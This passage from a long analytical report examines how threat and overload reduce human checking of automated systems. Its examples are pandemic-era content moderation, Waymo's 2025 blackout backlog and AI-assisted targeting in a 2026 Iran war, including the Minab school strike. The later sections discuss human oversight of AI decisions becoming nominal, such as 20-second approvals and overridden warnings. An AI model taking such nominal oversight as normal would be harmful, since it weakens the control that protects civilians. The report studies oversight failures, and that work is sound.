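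Driskell and Salas call this greater receptivity and regard it as mostly good. It could equally be a loss of confidence, since the two patterns were so evenly matched that neither answer was correct and the partner had nothing useful to offer. The experiment also combined the threat of gas with extra responsibility, so either could have caused the change. Driskell and Salas doubt that the result extends to large organisations. The leader in the experiment had only one partner to ask, but a leader with many subordinates may listen to a trusted few, much as Captain Rogers did on the Vincennes.

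Earlier experiments, as later described, mostly agree on how subordinates respond to stress but not on how leaders do. Hamblin found in 1958 that groups accepted more of their leader's suggestions during a crisis. Torrance found the same deference in military teams but noticed that leaders also asked for more opinions, and Lanzetta found more opinion-seeking and less competition for leadership in four-person groups under stress. Deference can be dangerous when the leader is the problem. In a study of simulated landings, captains pretended to be partly incapacitated, and a quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take over.

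Kamphuis thought tasks like judging checkerboards were too simple to show how teams work. He had 26 three-person teams of civilians plan a military evacuation. In each team, one member handled intelligence, one handled logistics and the leader handled operations. The teams received messages from patrols, local civilians and a radio station, some of which conflicted. Thirteen teams worked in a climatic chamber. A physician had told them that the oxygen might fall to the level found at 6,000 metres, which could cause vomiting or fainting, but the oxygen level never changed.

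The threatened teams made many more errors in their plans, a difference of about two standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of experiment. Their members discussed less, had a poorer overview and coordinated less well, and their leaders were more controlling. The teams also opened fewer of the relevant messages they had to look for.

Some of these results are less secure than others. Kamphuis used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. In a two-sided test, the difference in errors would still easily meet the usual 5% threshold, but the differences in messages opened, help given to teammates and how far leaders involved others would not. The leadership measures also came from questionnaires, so members may have been reporting how the session felt rather than what leaders did.

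The contrast with Driskell and Salas may come from how people got their information. The Navy students saw their partner's answer without asking for it and could adopt it without effort, while Kamphuis's teams had to open messages and start discussions. Threatened people might therefore accept more of the information they are given but do less to look for other information. No experiment has directly compared these two situations, and the opinion-seeking that Lanzetta and Torrance observed counts against this explanation. If it is right, it matters for automated advice, which usually appears without anyone having to ask.

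Kamphuis also found that preparation could prevent some effects of threat. In a second experiment, with 58 teams of Dutch officer cadets, some teams first clarified their roles and discussed who knew what. Threat harmed coordination and members' attention to each other's performance only in the teams that had not done this.

### Traders, Wikipedia editors and the pandemic

Real organisations are harder to study because researchers can't randomly assign threats to them. Romero, Uzzi and Kleinberg (2016), in *Social Networks Under Stress*, analysed about 22 million instant messages from a hedge fund with 184 employees. They looked at days when a stock's price moved by more than 5% after three quieter days. On those days, messages about the stock went more to colleagues than to outsiders, and more to people the sender already talked to often. Most of these patterns returned to normal within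 a day or two.

This looks like the narrowing that Staw and colleagues described, but threat may not be the cause. The pattern was much the same whether the price rose or fell, and some of those movements were presumably good news for the fund. A sudden change, or the extra work it brought, would explain it just as well. More employees also joined the conversation about the stock, so the fund drew on more of its own people while relying relatively less on outsiders.

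Zhang and colleagues studied a much longer shock. In October 2005 the Chinese government blocked Chinese Wikipedia in mainland China for almost a year, and many articles lost some of their editors. On those articles, a few people did a larger share of the editing, and editors undid each other's changes less often. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for the thesis. But if most people on one side of a dispute can no longer log in, the dispute can end without anyone feeling threatened. The effects were also strongest on articles with moderate losses and weaker on those with the heaviest, which is odd if more threat produces more rigidity.

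Studies of the COVID-19 pandemic describe both centralised authority and decisions informed by several sources. *Democratic Deviations* describes four organisations that had committed to spreading authority among their staff but centralised it during the crisis. The researchers chose these organisations because they had centralised, so the study can show how this happens but not how often. *Organizational decision making during COVID-19* reports interviews with 44 decision-makers from hospitals, schools, churches and other organisations in North Carolina. The interviewees drew on scientific authorities, data, their own experience of earlier crises and the decisions of similar organisations.

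That is a wide range of sources for people under threat, although they had weeks or months to consult them. The range may also be narrower than it looks, because the sources may be following one another. For example, if school districts close because other districts seem about to, a superintendent who consults nine of them learns very little about the virus.

Centralising decisions during a crisis can create problems of its own. In *Asymmetry in structural adaptation*, 93 four-person teams worked on a command simulation. Teams that moved from shared to centralised decisions had more trouble adapting than those that moved the other way. Kamphuis fears a similar problem in military units that normally spread information and authority widely. Under threat, authority may return to a commander who no longer has the knowledge to use it, leaving the unit worse off than one that was centralised all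 along.

### Where automated advice fits in

None of these experiments or field studies tested how threatened groups use automated advice. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) does not test this either, because it synthesises theory and earlier results. It applies the thesis to design for emergencies and recommends ways to reduce rigid responses, such as crew resource management, which trains flight crews to share information and speak up.

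The thesis suggests two opposite outcomes. A threatened group could come to rely on a central system as its main source of information, because the system gathers everything on one screen and a leader can read it without asking anyone. But threatened groups also fall back on what they know best, so staff might abandon a recently introduced system for the telephone and a whiteboard.

Whether a threat makes a group rely more or less on automated advice should depend on what the group has practised. The Patriot crews had trained to trust their system, whereas the air-warfare officer on the Vincennes relied on colleagues he knew. Suppose two hospitals assign beds with the same AI system, which one has used for two years and the other for two weeks. A sudden disaster might make the first rely on it more and the second less, and a study that averaged the two could find no effect.

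An organisation under threat may also buy an automated system without changing how its people work. ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* summarises a 2005 study by Clark Gilbert, who argued that seeing a change as a threat makes organisations willing to move money but more attached to their existing routines. Some organisations turn to automation in a crisis, as social media platforms did with content moderation in 2020. On Gilbert's account, others might install a new system quickly and then pass its output up the same slow chain of command. Staff may even work against it. In a survey of 229 IT professionals in eight countries, Martins and da Silva Junior linked threat rigidity to sabotage. They had also expected to link it to less learning within teams, but did not.

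With small changes, Driskell and Salas's procedure would be a good direct test of whether stress increases reliance on automated advice. Researchers could tell some students that the partner was an AI system, use patterns that have a correct answer, and count how many of the partner's wrong answers the students adopted with and without the threat of gas.

### One summary in place of four reports

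If a central system becomes the main channel, disagreements can disappear without the group noticing. Suppose a town is evacuating a nursing home during a flood. At 08:45, the crisis team must decide whether to send the buses over a bridge, and four reports have come in.

| Source | Time | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic camera | 08:05 | Cars are crossing the bridge. |
| River gauge | 08:10 | The water is below the road. |
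| Local radio | 08:15 | The bridge is open, according to the traffic camera. |
| Police patrol | 08:40 | Water is covering the road at the far end. |

An AI system replaces the reports with one line, "Bridge open, 94% confidence." The figure could come from assuming that the sources are independent, that each is right 80% of the time, and that the bridge was as likely to be open as closed before any reports. Each report of an open bridge then multiplies the odds that it is open by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and each report of a closed bridge divides them by 4. Three reports that it is open and one that it is closed give odds of 4 × 4 × 4 / 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%.

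But the radio station only repeated what the camera showed. Counting the two as one source lowers the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. The patrol's report is also 25 minutes newer than any other. If the river has risen quickly since 08:15, the earlier reports are out of date, and the patrol's report alone leaves a 20% chance that the bridge is open.

The summary therefore hides the conflict between the patrol and everyone else, along with the two facts the team would need to resolve it. Separate reports would have given a police officer on the team a reason to object, but now the officer has read the same line as everyone else. If all five members agree that the bridge is open, they are all relying on the same source. The system could link to the original reports, but a team under threat may not open them, since Kamphuis's threatened teams opened fewer of the messages they had to look for.

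Separate reports would not guarantee a better decision, because a real team might receive hundreds and never discuss the one that matters. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996), in *Diagnosing groups*, gave three-person teams of physicians two hypothetical cases to diagnose. Some facts were known to all three physicians and others to only one. The teams were more likely to discuss the facts that everyone knew, and raised them earlier. The patrol's report could be overlooked in the same way if only the police officer had seen it.

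A better summary could show everyone that the reports conflict: "Three reports say the bridge is open, the latest from 08:15. Police reported water across the road at 08:40." It takes a few seconds longer to read, but the team would then know to radio the patrol before the buses leave.

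## Content moderation in 2020 and the limits of review capacity

Checking can also decline because there are too few people to do it. Review capacity is the number of machine decisions that the available people can properly examine in a given time, and it can fall even if every reviewer stays calm and careful. In March 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent content moderators home because of the COVID-19 pandemic and let automated systems remove more posts and videos without human review. Both companies warned users to expect more mistakes and explained which mistakes they most wanted to avoid.

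### Fewer reviewers

Normally, YouTube's software sent videos that might break the rules to human reviewers. In March 2020, YouTube announced that the software would start removing some videos without human review, that some of these might not have broken any rules, and that appeals would take longer. The company would not issue strikes, its formal penalties against a channel, for these videos unless it was highly confident that they broke the rules. According to KPBS (2020), Twitter similarly promised not to suspend any account permanently based on automated decisions alone.

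Facebook (2020) announced on 16 March that it would send home all contract workers who reviewed content. It did not expect users to notice much, though it warned of slower responses and more mistakes. But three days later it said that it would never get to some of the posts users reported, and that it probably would not review removed posts again, even if the people who posted them objected.

In Facebook's *March 18 2020 press call transcript* (2020), Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, explained why many reviewers could not do the same work at home. Posts about suicide are distressing to review, and the offices provided mental health support and enforced breaks. Some of the work involved private data. Facebook therefore moved its most sensitive categories, including suicide, child exploitation and terrorism, to full-time employees, and put more people on some of them. Zuckerberg said this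 would leave less attention for posts that posed less immediate physical danger.

Zuckerberg expected little harm where the software worked well, and gave the example of terrorism, where software found 98% or 99% of the content that Facebook took down. That figure leaves out content that nobody found. If software finds 98 terrorist posts, users report two, and another 100 go unnoticed, the rate is still 98%.

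Human review returned gradually. In April, Facebook said it would bring a small number of volunteers back to its offices, and by August many reviewers were working from home. Michigan Public (2020) reported in November that Facebook relied on more than 15,000 moderators and that most were still at home. YouTube was bringing back more of its reviewers by September, according to Tubefilter (2020).

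### YouTube's preferred mistakes

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes a choice between removing too little and removing too much. Limiting its software to what the remaining reviewers could check would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. The company instead let the software remove more videos, knowing that reviewers would not check many of them. For violent extremism and child safety, it accepted lower accuracy to remove as much harmful material as possible.

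Suppose software flags 1,000 videos, of which 700 break the rules, and the remaining reviewers can check only 400. If the company removes only videos a reviewer has confirmed as harmful, about 280 harmful videos come down, about 420 stay up, and no harmless video comes down. If it removes everything the software flags, all 700 harmful videos come down, along with 300 harmless ones.

The table gives figures for YouTube. Those for 2019 come from Android Central's *YouTube removed nearly 6 million videos for violations in a three-month period*, and those for 2020 come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* and a later Tubefilter report.

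| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 5.9 million | 109,000 | 23,000 | 22% |
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | 41,000 | 25% |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% |

YouTube's video removals nearly doubled in April to June 2020, the first full quarter with fewer reviewers. Removals for violent extremism rose faster, from about 260,000 to 921,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. But the beginning of 2020 was a low starting point. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) gives almost 9 million removals for April to June 2019, so removals rose only about 27% over the year. By the second quarter of 2022, removals had fallen to about 4.4 million, according to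 Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines implementation update for Q2 2022*, but too much else had changed by then to attribute the fall to the return of reviewers.

The success rate of appeals is better evidence that accuracy fell, but it does not mean that half of all removals were wrong, because people whose videos broke no rules had more reason to appeal. Reinstated videos made up about 1.4% of removals in the second quarter, up from 0.7% in the first. The share of mistaken removals was probably higher, since fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal. YouTube says its reviewers normally clear millions of flagged videos each quarter. If the software flagged as many harmless videos as before and nobody reviewed them, there would have been millions of wrongful removals.

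### Where Facebook's enforcement fell

Facebook kept human reviewers on the most dangerous categories of content, but it acted on fewer posts in some of them. It took action on 911,000 pieces of suicide and self-injury content in the second quarter, down from 1.7 million in the first, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury*. It also acted on less content on Instagram in two categories, suicide and self-injury, and child nudity and sexual exploitation.

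Rosen (2020), Facebook's vice-president of integrity, attributed these falls to the shortage of reviewers in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*. The software also used human decisions in these categories to find and remove copies of the same material, so losing one reviewer could mean losing many automated removals.

The shortage of reviewers cannot explain the whole decline. Facebook acted on 5 million pieces of suicide and self-injury content in the last quarter of 2019, and most of the drop from that figure came in a quarter when reviewers were away for only about two weeks. The counts are also slightly uncertain, because Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* lists a later change to Facebook's figures for this category.

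Enforcement on Instagram recovered in the third quarter. Actions on suicide and self-injury rose from 277,400 to 1.3 million, and actions on child nudity and exploitation rose from 481,000 to 1.0 million. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*, credits better detection software for much of the general improvement and says that review capacity was still reduced. The contribution of the returning reviewers is therefore unclear.

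Facebook's actions against hate speech more than doubled, from 9.6 million in the first quarter of 2020 to 22.5 million in the second, after the company expanded its automation in several languages. Outsiders can't tell how many of those removals were mistakes, because Facebook often could not offer appeals. It also stopped measuring how common some kinds of forbidden content were on the site. The shortage of reviewers therefore reduced both the checking that might have prevented errors and the evidence of them.

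Both companies chose which checks to give up, much as the effort-saving explanation predicts. Their figures do not show whether individual reviewers also became less careful.

### Why queues grow suddenly

A company can estimate how close its reviewers are to their limit by calculating utilisation, the share of their time that reviewing takes up:

utilisation = cases per hour × hours per review / number of reviewers

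If one moderator receives 21 cases an hour and spends two minutes on each, reviewing takes 42 minutes of every hour, a utilisation of 70%. The same calculation applies to an officer who approves military targets or an engineer who approves an AI agent's commands.

Cases have to wait even when utilisation is below 100%, because they arrive in clusters. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random, review times vary randomly around their average, and one reviewer takes the cases in order. The average wait is then

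wait = review time × utilisation / (1 − utilisation)

| Cases per hour | Utilisation | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 70% | 4.7 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 58 minutes |
| 60 | 200% | Keeps growing |

When a moderator's caseload rises from 21 cases an hour to 27, the work grows by less than a third, but cases wait almost four times as long. At 21 cases an hour, the moderator is busy 70% of the time and can catch up after a cluster of cases. At 27, the moderator is busy 90% of the time and is often still behind when the next cluster arrives. At 60, the moderator must spend less than a minute on each case or leave some unreviewed.

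Losing reviewers has the same effect as gaining cases. Suppose ten moderators share 210 two-minute cases an hour, so each is busy 70% of the time. If four go home, the workload for the other six rises to 117% of their capacity, and the backlog grows even though cases are arriving at the same rate.

### Supervising several vehicles

Researchers who study remotely operated vehicles use a related calculation, called fan-out, to estimate how many vehicles one person can supervise. Nehme and Cummings (2007) explain in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* that fan-out depends on neglect time, which is how long a vehicle can run unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time, which is how long the operator must spend keeping it on track.

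fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs ten seconds of attention, the operator can deal with six others in the meantime, for a total, or fan-out, of seven. This leaves the operator no spare time, and the formula works only if the drones need help one after another and the operator always turns to the right one immediately. A later version adds waiting time to the interaction time. If each drone waits ten seconds for attention, fan-out falls to 60 / 20 + 1 = 4.

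In a simulation with 74 participants, reported in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found that busier operators also took longer to notice that a vehicle needed attention, which lengthened waits. Their computer model reproduced the results more accurately when it included this effect. Real waits may therefore be longer than the simple queue formula predicts, because it assumes that a reviewer starts the next case as soon as the last one is finished. The experiment concerned delays and does not show that busy operators accepted more wrong advice.

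These models are a poor guide to complex judgments. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, by Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, found that even for vehicles, neglect time and interaction time were too crude to predict many important kinds of behaviour. A moderator might recognise spam in five seconds but need 20 minutes to decide whether a post in an unfamiliar dialect is a threat. The formulas also do not account for the fact that people can shorten a review when they fall behind. A reviewer who approves everything after a two-second glance would score well on both utilisation and queue length.

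Another weakness is that the models usually treat requests for help as independent. Coventry University researchers found that one person could supervise five automated vehicles efficiently without becoming overwhelmed, but such a limit is of little use if all five vehicles need help at once.

### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's driverless taxis sent more requests than its human agents could promptly answer on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation first. Human "fleet response" agents answer these requests, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark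 signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (2026), the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a public hearing, reports that more than 1,500 cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Waymo blames slow responses for only part of the congestion, so it is unclear how many of the stalled cars were waiting for an answer.

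Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages. During the blackout, a single cause left many cars needing confirmation at the same time. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many cars it has per remote operator, so outsiders cannot work out how close the system normally was to its limit.

### When there are more cases than people can review

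An overloaded organisation can let cases queue, check only a sample, shorten each review, let the system decide without review, or turn the system off. Suppose a system makes 60 decisions an hour, six of them wrong, and the only reviewer needs two minutes to check each one properly. A full review catches any error.

| Choice | Result in the example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | 30 more cases are waiting after each hour. | After four hours, a new case waits about four hours. |
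| Sample | The reviewer checks 30 cases chosen at random. | About three of the six errors get through. |
| Shorten | The reviewer spends just under a minute on every case. | Errors that take longer to find get through. |
| Automate | The machine decides all 60 cases. | All six errors get through. |
| Stop | The machine makes no decisions. | The organisation loses the 54 correct decisions too. |

The choice between sampling cases and shortening reviews depends on how quickly reviewers can spot errors. If a reviewer spots 70% of errors in one-minute reviews, they catch about four an hour, compared with three by sampling, but if they spot only 30%, they catch about two. Short reviews suit obvious mistakes, such as a cooking video that software has labelled as terrorism, but not difficult diagnoses.

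The reviewer could do better than a random sample by checking the cases where an error would do the most harm, as Facebook tried to do, or those where the machine's confidence is lowest. The second method misses errors the machine makes with high confidence.

Stopping an automated system can also cause harm. Waymo paused its service during the blackout and directed its cars to pull over and park, because a car that halts in a traffic lane can block a fire engine. Sometimes a system can be stopped only in part. In March 2020, YouTube said it might keep some unreviewed videos out of search results and recommendations, which would limit how many people saw a harmful video without deleting a harmless one.

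After the blackout, Waymo increased automation by beginning to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This is sensible if the cars' decisions were usually right and agents were mostly confirming them, but Waymo's account does not cover how often agents overruled the cars. Automation is also less risky when people can reverse its mistakes. YouTube could restore videos and withheld most strikes, but a concert video restored a month after the event has still lost most of its audience.

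Human decisions also help to train moderation software, and Zuckerberg warned that Facebook's systems would get worse over the long term without them. An organisation that automates most decisions should therefore still have people check a small random sample. If reviewers check 100 decisions out of 10,000 and find 15 errors, the true error rate is probably between about 9% and 23%. That rough estimate would be enough to show that a system with a normal error rate of 5% had become much less reliable.

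## AI-supported targeting in the 2026 Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and US forces used AI to help prepare their targets. That morning an American missile hit a girls' school in the town of Minab. The published evidence suggests that haste led people to skip checks, but it does not establish that they failed to check an AI recommendation.

### From intelligence to strike

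The Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one screen. Before the war it suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer. It also helps staff choose weapons. Albergotti writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) that the system cuts hours or days of planning to minutes.

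Maven includes Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but accounts of Claude's role differ. Albergotti says it summarises documents. The New York Times (2026) reports that it helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. Air Force Times reports that it ranks targets and drafts legal justifications for strikes. If the last account is right, legal advisers are in a similar position to experimental participants who saw a machine's advice before forming their own view.

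Former officials and other people familiar with the process describe several points at which people review a target chosen in advance:

1. Each target has a numbered entry in a database, and an intelligence agency is responsible for keeping that entry up to date.
2. Staff nominate the target, legal advisers review it, and a commander approves it, usually a three-star general or admiral.
3. In the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, reviewers look at the target again. If something seems wrong, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images.
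4. After the strike, analysts assess the damage and whether the missile hit what the planners intended.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, said humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot. The students in Skitka's flight simulator also made the final decisions, but they followed most of the wrong directions they received.

### One target every 86 seconds

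US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. That is about one target every 86 seconds on the first day, and an average of about 342 a day, or one every four minutes, over the 38 days.

These figures are strike rates and do not show how long anyone spent reviewing a target. Many teams can work at once, so the time available for each target depends on the number of reviewers. If 100 people divided 1,000 targets among themselves and each worked 12 hours, they would have 72 minutes per target. Ten people would have about seven minutes. The Pentagon has not published the actual number of reviewers.

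Planners had also prepared many of the targets in advance. The United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades, and the Israeli military said the two countries spent "thousands of hours" building target lists. On the first day, a commander might therefore have taken seconds to approve a target that analysts had studied for days.

But an early review can go out of date. Three people familiar with US vetting told the Post that the campaign's speed and scale may have prevented fresh checks of older targets. Another said that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the analysts who maintained the database. If so, utilisation (how busy reviewers are) would be a better indicator of the quality of checking than the interval between strikes.

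The military has promoted Maven partly as a way to use fewer people. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes a claim by Vice Admiral Whitworth, who then led the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, that a 20-person team using Maven had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion. It also quotes his separate claim that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people had to check 1,000 decisions an hour, one person could spend 72 seconds on each. Whitworth did not say any team worked this way, and nobody has reported that one did in Iran.

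### The school in Minab

The missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school about an hour after the bombing began. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media gave higher figures, in one case 168 children and 14 adults.

The school building had once belonged to the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images show that a fence or wall had separated it from the base by 2016 and that it later had its own entrances and a sports field. The school also had a website.

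On 11 March, The New York Times reported military investigators' preliminary finding that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which still labelled the building a military target. The investigators did not yet know why nobody had double-checked the data.

Two later reports offer partial answers. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. CNN then reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence about potential targets was badly out of date. Two of its sources said the commanders did so for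 "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were built into the platform staff used to develop targets.

CNN's account is the best evidence that time pressure reduced checking, although it rests on anonymous sources. If it is accurate, commanders overrode correct automated warnings, much as the crew of Flight 447 disregarded a correct stall warning, so this was not automation bias in the usual sense.

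"Expediency" suggests that the commanders decided to save time, not that fear impaired their judgment. The decision was probably a poor one, because the warnings signalled a higher risk of error, a wrong strike could kill many people, and a check could be simple. Albergotti notes that an internet search might have revealed the school. However, the commanders did not know which entry was wrong, and they may have had to recheck hundreds. If 600 targets had warnings and each check took an hour, 50 analysts would need a 12-hour shift to check them all.

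That delay would have been impossible for the Patriot crews of 2003, but the United States and Israel chose when to start the war with Iran. They might have lost the advantage of surprise by waiting, but they could also have struck the other targets first and left the doubtful ones for later.

### What is not known about the role of AI

Press accounts conflict over AI's role in the error. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists. Summarising media reports that cite US officials, O'Connor lists over-reliance on AI alongside outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Palantir and Anthropic declined to comment to the Post in March.

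The building could have become a target in at least three ways. Maven may have proposed it from its own analysis of the data. It may have ranked an entry that people had put in the database years earlier, repeating their mistake and perhaps making the entry look more recently checked than it was. Or officers may have taken the building from an existing list without any AI recommendation. Automation bias could have contributed in the first two cases but not in the third.

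The Post reported that Maven identified targets for the campaign, which makes some involvement in this strike plausible, but no published document shows what, if anything, Maven displayed about the school. Nor is it clear who approved the target. According to The Decoder, an optional process called target vetting checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, but nobody has established whether commanders used it before this strike.

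According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures do not settle what went wrong at Minab, where the difficulty was knowing what people now used a building for, rather than recognising it in an image. The official database had the building's current use wrong.

Amnesty International USA reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that whether or not the military had used Claude in the strike, "a human made that final call". This may well be true, but his statement leaves open what that person had seen and whether they had time to question it.

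The Pentagon's inquiry could answer some of these questions. According to Cohen, the investigating officer submitted a first draft of the report in April, but Central Command held on to it. One US official said the delay arose because failures going back years had to be examined. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared.

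### Approval without control

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The notice for the hearing, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon or Palantir.

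One of them, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, later gave O'Connor two reasons for concern. Operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target, and machines combine so much of that intelligence that one design flaw can have outsized effects. His concern about time is consistent with the laboratory evidence, but he gave no measurements of how long reviewers spend. Design flaws would remain a concern even if reviewers had plenty of time, because they would all be looking at the same flawed summary.

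A bill introduced in the House in July would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). That could catch errors the AI introduces, but it might not have saved the school, because the outdated target database was a non-AI source and checking it would have repeated the mistake. A rule requiring recent evidence would have been more useful in that case.

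The military argues that speed brought large benefits. In a Washington Institute analysis, Air Force officer Patricia Brennan reports Cooper's claim that US forces achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days. Brennan also reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Two people familiar with Maven told the Post that the faster pace had also reduced Iran's ability to strike back.

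The benefit to aircrews is the more convincing part of this case. A pilot who learns of a missile battery 20 minutes late may already be within its range, and an unnecessary detour usually does far less harm than an unnecessary strike. This supports sending warnings quickly, but not approving targets quickly. The claim that the campaign met its aims is harder to assess, because it comes from the commander who ran it, and O'Connor reports that Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers in late November. There is also no comparison with a slower campaign with more thorough target checks.

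### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

Reports about Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected members of Hamas in Gaza, describe review times more directly. An intelligence source quoted by Airwars recalled spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Lavender had at one stage identified 37,000 potential targets. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve them all in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

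The Israeli military disputed this description in a statement to The Guardian in April 2024. It denied using AI to identify terrorists, said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine targets independently. Even if the rules say this, some analysts may have spent only 20 seconds on a target. However, the source's account is one person's memory and does not show how typical those reviews were or whether they had become shorter as the number of targets grew.

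### Records that would show whether checking declined

Participants in the experiments mostly decided whether to check one piece of advice at a time, but in the Iran campaign a commander who bypassed a warning could remove a check from many targets at once. Analysts further down the chain might then work carefully and still pass on an error. The correct information was also on the screen in most experiments, but at Minab it was in a separate tool, so a reviewer could have studied the target entry for an hour without finding it.

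The campaign does not show how much reliance on AI rose with the pace. To measure that, investigators would need records of:

- when each reviewer opened a target file and approved or rejected it, and how many reviewers were on duty
- which images and reports the reviewer opened, and how old they were
- which warnings someone overrode, and who did so
- whether the target came from Maven, an older list or both, and what Maven displayed about it

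The pace of strikes varied enough to allow a useful comparison, falling from more than 1,000 on the first day to an average of about 320 a day over the next 37. If the logs showed that reviewers rejected 2% of targets on the busiest day and 8% on quieter ones, reviewers might have checked less on the busy day, or planners might have saved their best-established targets for it. To find out, investigators could have new analysts re-examine a random sample of approved targets without knowing when they were approved. If 6% of the busy day's approvals were found to be unsound, compared with 1% on quieter days, the reviewers had let more errors through. Investigators could then compare targets that Maven proposed with those from older lists to see whether the increase was larger for Maven's.

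It is doubtful whether the military keeps all of these records. After US strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, an official said that AI had helped identify the targets. When Airwars asked about one of those strikes, which had killed a 20-year-old student, a Central Command spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played any part. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among those the official had described.

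There are also fewer staff who could do such a review. Air Force Times reports that Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's civilian protection centre by about 90% in February, and reduced Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one. Cohen's sources said that, as of early July, the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the detailed assessment that normally follows a notable strike. They added that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it to avoid the same mistake.

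## The US Navy's stress training after the Vincennes

After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655 in 1988, the US Navy spent about nine years studying how officers make decisions under pressure and how to train them. Its researchers taught officers to argue against their own first impressions and developed training that exposes people to stress gradually. Other researchers later had people practise with automated systems that made mistakes. Most of this training worked in classrooms and simulators, but there is very little evidence about whether trainees still check their information in a real emergency.

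### The TADMUS programme

The Navy created its training programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), in response to two opposite mistakes. In 1987 the captain of the frigate Stark judged an approaching Iraqi aircraft harmless and did not fire, and the aircraft attacked his ship. A year later the captain of the Vincennes judged an airliner hostile and fired. Training officers to be slower to fire would have made the second mistake less likely but the first more likely.

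Two Navy research centres, in San Diego and Orlando, ran the programme jointly (Riffenburgh, 1991, *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Program Study Initial Design*). Researchers built a simulated combat information centre with six linked consoles, where teams dealt with approaching aircraft whose intentions were unclear. The researchers could vary the workload and the ambiguity of the information separately.

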